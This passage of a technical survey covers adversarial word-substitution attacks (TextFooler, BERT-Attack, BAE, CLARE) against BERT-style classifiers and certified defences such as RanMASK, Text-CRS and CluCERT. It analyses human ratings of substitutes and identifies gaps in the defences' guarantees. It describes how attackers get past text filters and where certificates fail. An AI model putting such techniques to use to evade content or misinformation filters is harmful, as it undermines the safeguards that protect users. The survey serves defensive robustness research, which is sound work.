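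Training on words suggested by BERT also protects mainly against attacks that use the same source. It reduced the success of those attacks by 35% to 52%, and of attacks with counter-fitted words by 10% to 20%. Counter-fitted lists are thus no worse in this respect than BERT's suggestions.

Even the small reduction against BERT's words may have little to do with synonyms. On IMDB, Yoo and Qi also trained a BERT classifier on extra texts from SSMBA, which generates varied training examples without an attack. This lowered the success rate of the attack with BERT's words to 59.6%, slightly below the 61.7% after A2T training. On the other three collections, A2T training did slightly better than SSMBA.

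Testing a defended model only on texts that fooled another model can make its protection against substitutes outside its list look much stronger than it is. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews in which substitutes suggested by BERT had fooled an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained with A2T labelled 75.9% of these reviews correctly, but when the attack could search for substitutes against that classifier directly, it succeeded on 61.7% of reviews.

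The experiment is limited because the classifiers had no certificate and Yoo and Qi did not separate listed substitutes from unlisted ones, so some of BERT's words may also have been counter-fitted neighbours. BERT's words were also more damaging from the start. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of them change the meaning of the text. If so, a new label may be correct, and training should not prevent it.

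*SemRoDe*, the 2024 training method, makes a more optimistic claim. Its starting point is that word swaps move texts into a separate region of the classifier's internal representation, where the classifier has seen few examples. The training adds a penalty for the distance between original and altered texts as two whole groups:

total loss = loss on the original texts + λ × distance between the two groups

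where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since the penalty applies to the groups and not to particular pairs of words, it might also help with substitutes from other sources. *SemRoDe* reports that the method works across sets of word vectors even when they have few substitutes in common. Like A2T, it offers no certificate.

### What is missing, and the work of 2025 and 2026

No published experiment seems to compare listed with unlisted substitutes on the same certified classifier, with everything else held constant. It would not be hard to run. One could collect BERT's candidates for each position, split them by whether the defender's list contains them, and give the same search equal numbers from each group. The difference in accuracy would show how much the list contributes, and accuracy against the unlisted group would show how much resistance remains without it.

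The certified defences of 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence about unlisted substitutes. Bouri and Saoud tested growth-bound training with four attacks, none of which uses a masked language model. Two of them, PWWS and PSO, take their substitutes from dictionaries, so many should be missing from a list of GloVe neighbours. If the attacks ran with their usual sources, the high accuracy under PSO suggests real resistance to unlisted words. But training the classifier to be less sensitive to its inputs could also have weakened the signal that guides the attack. The rescaling test of Raina and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations.

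*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports TextFooler and BERT-Attack results for the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which have 110, 125 and 250 million parameters and are small by current standards. There appear to be no results from 2025 or 2026 on how well a much larger model with a list-based defence withstands contextual substitutes.

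## Whether substitutes outside the list keep the meaning

The gap between the lists and the attacks arguably matters little. A certificate only needs to cover substitutions that keep a text's meaning, and attacks that take their words from BERT mostly make substitutions that change it. Most of what a list omits is therefore no real threat, and a classifier that relabels an altered text may be responding to a real change in meaning.

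The argument depends on how often readers accept the attacks' substitutes. It also depends on whether readers are judging if the meaning stays the same or only if the label does, since a substitute can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label.

### How people rated single substitutes

Hauser and colleagues collected substitutions that TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE made against BERT classifiers. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of text fragments, with the changed word highlighted and a window of 11 words visible. Five workers rated each pair on a seven-point scale for how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. For another 100 substitutions per attack, ten workers saw only the two words.

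In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. They also mixed in test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, in context | Rated above 6, in context |
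|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

A rating of 5 means "Somewhat Agree", so the workers rejected 93% of BERT-Attack's substitutes and 97% of BAE's even by this mild standard. The samples are small, and the true share of BERT-Attack's substitutes that pass could be anywhere between about 3% and 14%, but the ranking is still fairly clear. PWWS's rating fell by more than a point when the workers saw the context, as one would expect from an attack that often picks synonyms for the wrong sense.

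The developers of these attacks had reported much better ratings. Hauser and colleagues blame how the earlier studies presented the texts. Judges who are asked whether two long documents are similar will probably say yes without looking for the few words that differ.

The attacks' search also tends to select substitutes that change the meaning, because it keeps the words that most mislead the classifier. On AG News, 66% of the words that BERT-Attack replaced were relatively more frequent in the correct topic than in any other. The share was 23% for their substitutes, slightly below the 25% expected if the words were unrelated to the four topics. Some of these substitutes may have fooled the classifier because they suggest another topic.

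### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every substitute in it is acceptable. They estimate the share of valid texts among the successful attacks as

share of valid texts = p(1)·v + p(2)·v² + p(3)·v³ + …

where p(n) is the share of successful attacks that changed n words, and v is the share of single substitutes that the workers accepted. For TextFooler, v is 0.24. A text with three changes is then valid with a probability of 0.24³, or about 1.4%. For BERT-Attack, with v at 0.07, the same calculation gives about 0.03%. After averaging over the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, less than 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. They conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve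 the meaning.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one substitute's quality is independent of the others'. It may not be, because some texts have many good synonyms available and others have none. If all the acceptable substitutes were in the same texts, and every text had three changes, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid instead of 1.4%. For BERT-Attack the maximum would be 7%.

Hauser and colleagues accept that the assumption is false but think it makes their estimate too generous. They argue that readers become less willing to accept a sentence as changes accumulate, even if each change is acceptable by itself. They also point out that all the attacks except PWWS choose the final substitute for its similarity to the original, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones. For a text with several changes, this does lower the chance that all of them are valid.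 But if a text has only one change, that change is also the last, so it should be more likely to be valid than the formula assumes. Texts with one change probably contribute most of the estimated total, since the probabilities shrink so quickly with each further change. Even so, if BERT-Attack's single changes were twice as likely to be valid as its average change, the estimate would only rise from under 2% to under 4%.

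The requirement that every substitute be acceptable matters more than the independence assumption. Chiang and Lee print a news item about painkillers that the BAE attack had altered. One change turned "cardiovascular problems" into "cardiovascular harm", which most readers would accept. Another replaced the drug name Bextra with "cd", so the patients "take cd". That substitution alone changes the meaning of the text, however good the others are.

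### What similarity limits remove

If most successes depend on bad substitutes, an attack that has to avoid them should succeed less often. Hauser and colleagues found this when they required a counter-fitted similarity above 0.5 between each word and its replacement. BERT-Attack lost about three quarters of its successes on AG News and nearly half on Yelp. BAE's success rate, already low because of its strict limit on sentence similarity, fell from 14.27% to 0.32% on AG News and from 31.50% to 0.41% on Yelp.

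These results support the argument, because the workers also accepted substitutes more often when they were close to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors. Most of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News therefore used the kind of substitute that readers tend to reject.

But BERT-Attack still fooled the classifier on a fifth of the news items and half of the reviews. A substitute can pass the limit and still be unfair, since all of TextFooler's substitutes pass it and the workers accepted only 24% of them. It can also be missing from a defender's list, because those lists use stricter limits. For example, a word with a similarity of 0.6 passes the attack's limit but isn't on the lists of Ye and colleagues or Jia and colleagues. The remaining successes therefore use a mixture of listed and unlisted words, some fair and some unfair.

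TextFooler sets a minimum sentence similarity, but the version that Hauser and colleagues tested compares each new text with the previous altered version instead of the original, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. When they changed it to compare with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. When they required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, it fell to 7.51% on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

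Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had reached a similar result. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed that a fair substitution should score at least 4, which means "Agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Morris and colleagues then looked for limits at which people would agree, and settled on 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They also added a grammar checker. The effect on TextFooler's attacks against BERT was drastic:

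| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the success rate. With only the other two restrictions in place, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%.

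This is encouraging for anyone who uses BERT as a classifier, but it is weak evidence about unlisted words. TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors, and a minimum similarity of 0.9 leaves only very close neighbours, most of which a defender's list would contain. So the experiment measures how many attacks still succeed when the attacker can use roughly only the words on the defender's list. An attack that could use every fair substitute, including those whose vectors are far from the original word's, might succeed more often. Hauser and colleagues also criticise the 0.9 limit, because it discards all the lower-similarity substitutes that their workers accepted.

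### Dictionary synonyms among the candidates

Chiang and Lee examined the candidate substitutes before any attack had chosen among them. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items and collected 30 candidates for each from three sources. Then they checked how many were WordNet synonyms for the word's sense in its sentence.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, matching sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
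|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When the original word is hidden, BERT produces one matched-sense synonym for every 12 or 13 words that an attacker wants to replace. The counter-fitted vectors, from which most defenders take their lists, produce only one for every four or five words. BERT's low rate is therefore not strong support for the idea that its suggestions are no threat, since by this standard nearly everything in a list of 30 neighbours is unfair too.

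A defender's list is shorter than 30 words and stays closer to the original, so its eight nearest neighbours are presumably better on average than the next 22. But all 30 neighbours together contain an average of 0.22 matched-sense synonyms. Even if these were all among the first eight, they would make up less than 3% of a full list.

Choosing closer neighbours also doesn't reliably give better substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates matched-sense synonyms from other kinds of substitute, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms, which counter-fitting deliberately moves away, and at least 0.900 against random words. It scored only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense and 0.433, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. A stricter similarity limit therefore tends to keep "markets" and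 "marketed" for "market" while dropping true synonyms.

On AG News, 43% of the substitutes made by the strict version of TextFooler were other forms of the original word, and only 4% were synonyms that matched its sense. One altered item refers to "turmoil in world oil marketed". The grammar checker was supposed to prevent such errors, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, it found an average of 0.97 errors.

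Limits on sentence similarity are even weaker. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as most attacks do. Similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when the replacements were random common words, and antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. A sentence similarity of 0.8 or 0.85 is therefore very weak evidence that an attack preserves the meaning, though many papers offer it as such.

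Chiang and Lee, however, treat membership in a WordNet synonym set as a minimum requirement for a fair substitute, and they did not ask people about the words in the last column of the table. Human ratings suggest that the requirement is too strict. Of the words that TextFooler inserted into AG News items, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms, and a further 8.3% were synonyms for other senses or other forms of the word. The workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutes. Even if readers accepted every word in those two groups, about 15 of the 24 percentage points would have to come from words that WordNet does not connect to the original. The two studies used different samples, so the exact figure means little, but the difference is too large to be an accident of sampling.

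### The same label with a different meaning

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, so a substitution should count as fair if the original label is still correct afterwards. This can allow many more substitutions than requiring the meaning to stay the same. In another example from Chiang and Lee, TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia". The new version is false, and the workers in Hauser and colleagues' study would have been right to reject it. But it is still the same kind of news story, so a topic classifier that changes its label because of these words has made a mistake.

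Occasionally a substitute keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured both for sentiment. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, taken from film and business reviews. The survey covered nine attacks, all of which had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Participants first labelled texts as positive or negative without knowing which ones a program had altered. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes"). The table gives the seven attacks most relevant to the question. FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster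 version of the genetic attack, and its substitutes come closest to a defender's list.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 2.07 |
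| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, gap filled | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | – |

Readers label texts altered with counter-fitted synonyms nearly as accurately as unaltered ones. On texts altered by BAE and CLARE, they do little better than chance, which strongly supports the argument for those two attacks. Their accuracy on BERT-Attack texts is in between, level with PWWS and higher than PSO, although PWWS and PSO take their substitutes from dictionaries. The source of the substitutes therefore doesn't by itself determine whether they keep the meaning.

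By a rough estimate, more than half of BERT-Attack's successes were real mistakes by the classifier, because the altered texts still deserved their original label. Readers misjudged 11.2% of the unaltered texts and agreed with the original label on 71.1% of the altered ones. If every altered text either kept its sentiment or reversed it completely, and readers misjudged 11.2% in both cases, about 23% must have reversed. If the damaged texts instead became so unclear that readers simply guessed, about 46% must have been damaged. For BAE and CLARE, the same two calculations give between 14% and 57% of texts that still deserved their original label.

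So less than 2% of BERT-Attack's successes are valid if every substitute must preserve the meaning, and more than half are valid if the text only has to keep its sentiment. The two studies used partly different texts, but most of the gap must come from the difference in standards. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, makes the same distinction. Crowd workers labelled 5,581 altered texts for it, and the paper describes keeping the label as a narrow aspect of keeping the meaning. Labels sometimes change outright, as in one of the paper's examples, where an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

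Other studies also find that attacks preserve labels more often than meanings. In Jin and colleagues' human evaluation, original and altered texts had the same label for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI sentence pairs. Meng and Wattenhofer's *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that readers' accuracy on IMDB was only 2% lower for altered reviews than for originals. Attacks can rank differently on label preservation and similarity. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), TextFooler's texts were the most similar to the originals, but another attack preserved the sentiment better.

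Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, while FGA changed at most 20%. This probably makes FGA's rating for meaning look better by comparison, since readers found the meaning less well preserved in texts with more changes. It should affect the labels less, because the number of changes made no measurable difference to them.

These results also affect how to interpret accuracy under attack. If nearly half of readers abandon the original label, as they did with BAE and CLARE, a defence's low accuracy may partly reflect real changes in the text, and very high accuracy may mean that the defence has learned to ignore those changes.

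How much of a text's meaning an attacker has to preserve depends on the attack's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news has to mislead people as well as the filter, so it must keep its message and look as if a person wrote it. Their participants suspected that a computer was involved in 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Other readers don't mind alterations. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegal copy of a document, know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and are satisfied as long as they can still use it. An advertiser trying to get past a spam filter needs to keep the offer and the link, but not much else.

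### Fair substitutes that a list omits

The argument also fails to show that unlisted substitutes are no threat, even if most are unfair, because an attacker needs only one that works. Some fair ones clearly exist. Chiang and Lee give the full candidate lists for several words in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". When BERT can see the original word, its candidates for "sets" include "announces", and its candidates for "private" include "independent". Both would be fair substitutes in this headline. Neither is among the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of the word it replaces, so a list of the nearest eight would omit them too. The neighbours of "sets" include "gambling", "toys" and "betting".

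No ordinary thesaurus lists "announces" as a synonym of "sets", but it works here because a team that announces a launch date has normally also set one. Many fair substitutes depend on the situation in this way, and a table of synonyms for single words cannot supply them. Similarly, CLARE's change from "cybersecurity" to "security" in the news item about a government official loses a detail but keeps the story and its topic the same.

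*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used human annotators to check altered texts for a benchmark of sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. It generated the texts with 14 methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, typing errors and paraphrases, and removed word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Only about 10% of the generated examples passed the human check, which required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. The examples that failed include ambiguous ones as well as ones whose label had changed.

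The 10% were enough to build a difficult benchmark. Its test set contains 324 examples made with BERT-Attack, compared with 431 made with TextFooler. ELECTRA, a large model, averaged 93.16 points on the original tasks and 41.69 on the new ones. That drop reflects all types of alteration, including handwritten examples, so it doesn't measure the effect of BERT's substitutes alone. Still, the 324 BERT-Attack examples passed a demanding check of their labels and misled the models that Wang and colleagues used to select them.

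An attacker can sort texts in the same way. Standard attacks don't do this, because their developers compete mainly on success rates. For a 2024 contest on fooling misinformation classifiers, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, raised the number of BERT's candidates per word from 36 to 72 and loosened a threshold for accepting them. Their success rate against a RoBERTa fact-checking classifier rose from 79% to 84%, but they acknowledge that the new version also picks words less related to the originals. The share of fair substitutes in such an attack's output therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of texts with a fair and successful variant. An attacker who looked for fair substitutes might find considerably more of these texts.

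None of these studies sorted the substitutes by whether a defender's list contained them, and they tested ordinary classifiers rather than certified ones. The share of successful attacks that are fair could well be lower on certified texts, because the certificate has already ruled out attacks that use only listed synonyms. Measuring that share would require attacking a certified classifier with BERT's candidates and asking readers whether each successful text still means the same as the original and which label it deserves.

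## Guarantees over wider sets of replacement words

A defender could try to guard against BERT's suggestions by running BERT on the text and adding its most probable words for each position i to the list S(x,i). The definition of B(x) permits this because a substitution set may depend on the whole original text, as those of Jia and colleagues already do.

### What happens when BERT's candidates join the list

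With interval bounds, every added word whose vector lies outside the box makes the box wider. If the coordinates of all candidate words followed the same bell curve, the box would be about 3.0 standard deviations wide for a word with eight substitutes and about 4.5 for a word with 48. The real growth is probably larger, because a defender chooses synonyms that are close together, while BERT's candidates only have to fit the sentence. In the earlier example, adding just "solid" to the list for "good" lost the certificate.

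Randomized smoothing has a similar problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, describe Text-RS, which adds random noise to the word vectors and takes a majority vote over the noisy copies. They calculate how much noise a guarantee needs. If the attacker replaces m words, the noise on word i must have a standard deviation σᵢ of at least

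σᵢ ≥ 2√m · Dᵢ / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Dᵢ is the distance from word i to its farthest listed synonym, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With shares of 90% and 10%, the noise level σᵢ must be at least 0.78 times Dᵢ for one replaced word and 2.34 times Dᵢ for nine. A single distant synonym therefore raises the noise required for the whole position. More noise makes the copies harder to classify, which narrows the gap between the vote shares and raises the required noise further.

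Zhang and colleagues warn that long synonym lists make training difficult and usually reduce accuracy a lot. To address this, they let training scale down the noise on each word, but by the same formula this also shrinks the distance the guarantee covers.

Antonyms cause a more basic problem. If the set for "good" in "The food was good" includes "bad", a classifier can be certified on the sentence only if it also labels "The food was bad" positive. An attacker can skip a poor candidate, but a defender has to prove that the label holds for every candidate in the set. Chiang and Lee counted an average of 0.09 antonyms among BERT's 30 candidates for a visible word. At that rate, a text with 33 replaceable words would have about three antonyms in its sets. A dictionary filter would remove "bad" but might leave "inedible", which reverses the opinion without being a dictionary antonym of "good".

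### Freezing the sets on the original text

Attacks like BAE query BERT for new candidates after every substitution, so they have no fixed set S(x,i) that a defender could certify. The defender can create one by running BERT once on the original text and keeping those candidates even when other words change. This gives an ordinary certified set B(x) and matches how BERT-Attack collects its candidates.

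Frozen sets leave out texts that an attacker can reach step by step. As an invented example, suppose BERT's candidates in "The bank raised its rates" are "lender" and "government" for "bank", and "fees" and "prices" for "rates". The frozen sets give nine texts, counting the original. But after BAE has changed "bank" to "government", it runs BERT again on "The government raised its …" and may get "taxes". The sentence "The government raised its taxes" is not among the nine, although both new words came from BERT.

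Covering every sequence of substitutions would be infeasible. In a 40-word text with 50 candidates per position, an attacker has 2,000 choices for the first substitution and about 3.9 million sequences of two. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of five, and the defender would need BERT's candidates for each intermediate text.

Frozen sets also tend to be asymmetric. BERT may propose "enough" for "many" in one sentence, but not "many" for "enough" in the altered sentence. A defender who receives the altered sentence and computes its sets may therefore get a certificate that doesn't cover the original. With a symmetric list like the one in *SAFER*, a certificate for the received text means that any original an attacker could have turned into it with listed swaps gets the same label.

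### Text-CRS: ranks and distances

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) offers separate certificates for replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. Two of these certificates matter for contextual substitutes. The paper is by a different team from the one behind Text-RS.

The certificate for synonyms uses a list based on GloVe vectors, ordered from the closest synonym to the most distant. Each random copy replaces words with their synonyms, and close synonyms are more likely than distant ones. The guarantee limits the sum of the ranks of all substitutes, where the original word has rank 0 and its closest synonym has rank 1:

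sum of ranks ≤ max{ ln(p_A/p_B) / 2ε, −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε }

The value of ε is 5 divided by the length of the list. With 250 synonyms per word and vote shares of 95% and 5%, the limit is 115. An attacker could then replace 28 words with their fourth-closest synonyms, or one word with its 115th. With 50 synonyms per word, the same shares give a limit of 23. This certificate does not cover unlisted substitutes because they have no rank.

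The certificate for insertions doesn't depend on a list. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to all the word vectors, shuffles the words and guarantees the answer as long as the vectors move by less than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Zhang and colleagues point out that a guarantee over changes to a word's vector also applies to replacements, because replacing a word moves its vector. The guarantee therefore covers a contextual substitute if its vector is close enough to the original word's, whether or not any synonym list contains it.

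The distance is short, however. Zhang and colleagues measured how far 65,713 words are from their neighbours in BERT's vector space. A radius of 2 covers about 53% of changes to one of a word's five nearest neighbours, but only about 11% of changes to one of its 50 nearest. At their lowest noise level for BERT, 0.5, even a unanimous vote among 100,000 copies gives a radius of only about 1.9, with their 0.1% allowance for sampling error. All the changes share this distance, so four substitutes at a distance of 1 each would use up a radius of 2. BERT also often proposes words whose vectors are far from the original's, such as "announces" for "sets" in the headline about a spaceflight.

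The published accuracies look much stronger than these distances, but they are reported without a radius, so a text may count as certified even if the guaranteed change is too small to include a single different word. With BERT at the lowest noise level, the synonym certificate reached 92.8% certified accuracy on AG News and 89.6% on IMDB, compared with 92.0% and 86.4% for SAFER on the same synonym sets. The insertion certificate reached 93.6% and 90.8%. Separate curves in the paper show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, then dropping abruptly to zero.

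The paper's only test with a masked language model used the version of BAE that inserts words. The insertion certificate achieved an average certified accuracy of 77.1% on texts that this attack had altered. Zhang and colleagues made those texts by attacking undefended classifiers, so the attack never searched for weaknesses in the defended ones. They also computed the certificates around the altered texts. Such a certificate guarantees the label of texts near the altered one, but it doesn't show that the original text's certificate would have covered the altered text.

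### CluCERT: synonyms as noise

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, aims for a stronger guarantee for large language models. The guarantee would cover any change to up to d words, including every contextual substitute. Its WordNet-based synonym pool only supplies the noise for the vote and does not limit which words the attacker can use.

The method first has a language model rank the words of the text by importance and keep a fixed number of them. The program then makes random copies of the shortened text by hiding some words and filling the gaps with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group. Finally, the classifier labels the remaining copies, and the program calculates the largest d that the vote supports.

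The table shows the average d for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which was already old in 2025. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems. SelfDenoise, an earlier method, asks a language model to fill in the hidden words, while RanMASK leaves them hidden. All three methods worked on shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
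| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The proof behind CluCERT's figures seems to have a gap. It assumes that if a copy hides every word the attacker changed, the original and the altered text produce the same copy. This is true if the replacements for hidden words depend only on the visible words, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms. If an attacker changes "good" to "dreadful", the copy of the original might contain "fine" at that position and the copy of the altered text "awful". The attacker's change then still affects the copies after masking, and the two votes need not have any copies in common.

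The other steps weaken the guarantee further. The radius applies to the shortened text, but altering one word of the full text might change which words the language model keeps, and so change several words of the shortened version. Grouping can also magnify an attacker's influence. If the program discards half the copies, a change that affects 10% of all copies can affect 20% of those that remain. Yet *CluCERT* applies the same limit to the votes before and after grouping. Until someone repairs these steps, its averages are better read as estimates of stability than as proven radii.

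### RanMASK: any word at a few positions

RanMASK, the defence by Zeng and colleagues, avoids the problem with synonyms by hiding words without replacing them. To classify a text of h words, it makes many copies, each showing k randomly chosen words and hiding the others. From "I truly like this movie", one copy might show only "I … like … movie". A classifier trained on such fragments labels each copy, and the defence returns the most common label.

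The guarantee covers every text x′ of the same length that differs from x in at most d positions. The proof divides the copies into two groups. If a copy hides all the changed positions, it looks exactly the same whether the program made it from x or from x′, so it gets the same label. The share of copies that show at least one of d changed positions is

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Only these copies can change their vote. Let p(x) be the share of all copies of x that get the correct label, and let β be the share of correct labels among the copies of x that show a changed position. At worst, the attacker turns all of those correct labels into wrong ones, so

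p(x) − p(x′) ≤ βΔ

The correct label keeps its majority if p(x) − βΔ > 0.5. Zeng and colleagues estimate p(x) from 5,000 copies and use a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence.

The proof does not depend on which words the attacker substitutes, so it applies equally to WordNet synonyms, BERT suggestions and misspellings. The guarantee does not cover deletions. Zeng and colleagues argue that it can cover insertions if one adds a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word. But the certificate then applies to the text with the blanks, and a defender would have to compute it for every place where a blank could go.

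Take a 40-word text with 4 words visible in each copy, and let the attacker change 5 words. There are 91,390 possible copies, of which 52,360 hide all five changed words. The other 39,030 show at least one, so Δ is 0.427. Suppose that 90% of the copies of the original get the correct label. The result then depends on β:

- If β is also 0.90, the correct label keeps at least 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.427 = 0.516 of the votes, and the text has a certificate.
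- If β is 1, the limit is 0.90 − 0.427 = 0.473, and the text has no certificate for five changes, although it still has one for four.

(These figures leave out the small allowance for sampling, which doesn't change either result.)

### Whether β can be an average

Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p(x), as in the first calculation. To support this, they estimated β for 200 random sets of positions in each text and found that the averages were almost identical to p(x). The 2021 preprint reports this result for AG News, and the 2023 journal version adds SST-2 and keeps the approximation.

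The experiment had to give this result because correct and incorrect copies are equally likely to show a changed position. Every copy of the 40-word text shows four words, and a random set of five positions includes at least one of them with probability 0.427, whichever four they are. Averaged over all sets of five positions, β therefore equals p(x) exactly for any classifier, however fragile.

An attacker starts with the most influential words rather than choosing positions at random. Copies that show those words are the most likely to get the correct label, so β tends to be higher for the attacker's positions than on average. In the example, the certificate is valid only if β is below about 0.937 for every one of the 658,008 sets of five positions, and an average of 0.90 does not guarantee that.

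An invented football report shows how the approximation can fail. Suppose five of its 40 words, such as "striker" and "penalty", make the topic obvious. All 39,030 copies that show at least one of these words get the label "sports". Of the 52,360 other copies, 43,221 also get it, because the rest of the report contains clues too. Since 90% of all copies are correct, the approximation certifies the report against any five changes. But β is 1 for these five positions. If the attacker replaces them with words that make every affected copy look like business news, only 43,221 copies, or 47.3%, are still correct, and the label changes. A real attacker might not find words that change the label of every affected copy, but a certificate has to hold even if such words exist.

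*CluCERT* makes the same substitution for its own factor, on the stated assumption that whether a copy shows a changed word is approximately independent of whether the classifier labels that copy correctly. An attack that targets influential words is designed to violate this independence. Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to RanMASK, that computing its exact radius requires a search and is impractical.

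The search may be more practical than it sounds for short texts. Hiding 5 words of a 20-word text gives 15,504 different copies. Zeng and colleagues give the number as 1,860,480, but they count each copy 120 times, once for every order of choosing the five words. For the 40-word text, a defender could label all 91,390 copies, about 18 times as many as RanMASK uses now, and then calculate β for every set of five positions. This would soon become impossible for longer texts with more visible words.

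Setting β to 1 is always safe, and it turns the theorem into the one that Levine and Feizi published for images in 2020. It weakens the guarantee moderately. For news items of about 30 to 60 words with a tenth of the words visible, a text certified against five changes under the approximation is still certified against four with β at 1.

### The published radii

RanMASK's main result is a median radius of 5 words on AG News and 2 on SST-2, meaning that at least half of the test texts are classified correctly and certified against that many arbitrary word changes. A larger radius requires hiding more words, which lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. The last column of the table gives the largest d for which 1 − Δ exceeds 0.5, assuming a text length of 43 words for AG News and 20 for SST-2. No text of that length can have a larger radius, even if all its copies get the correct label.

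| Texts | Words hidden | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median radius as reported | Largest radius the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News | 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |
| SST-2 | 20% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 40% | 91.2% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
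| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |

On AG News, raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by about five points. On SST-2, reaching a median of 2 lowers accuracy by about nine to eleven points compared with hiding 20% of the words. When RanMASK hid 90% of the words in SST-2, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing.

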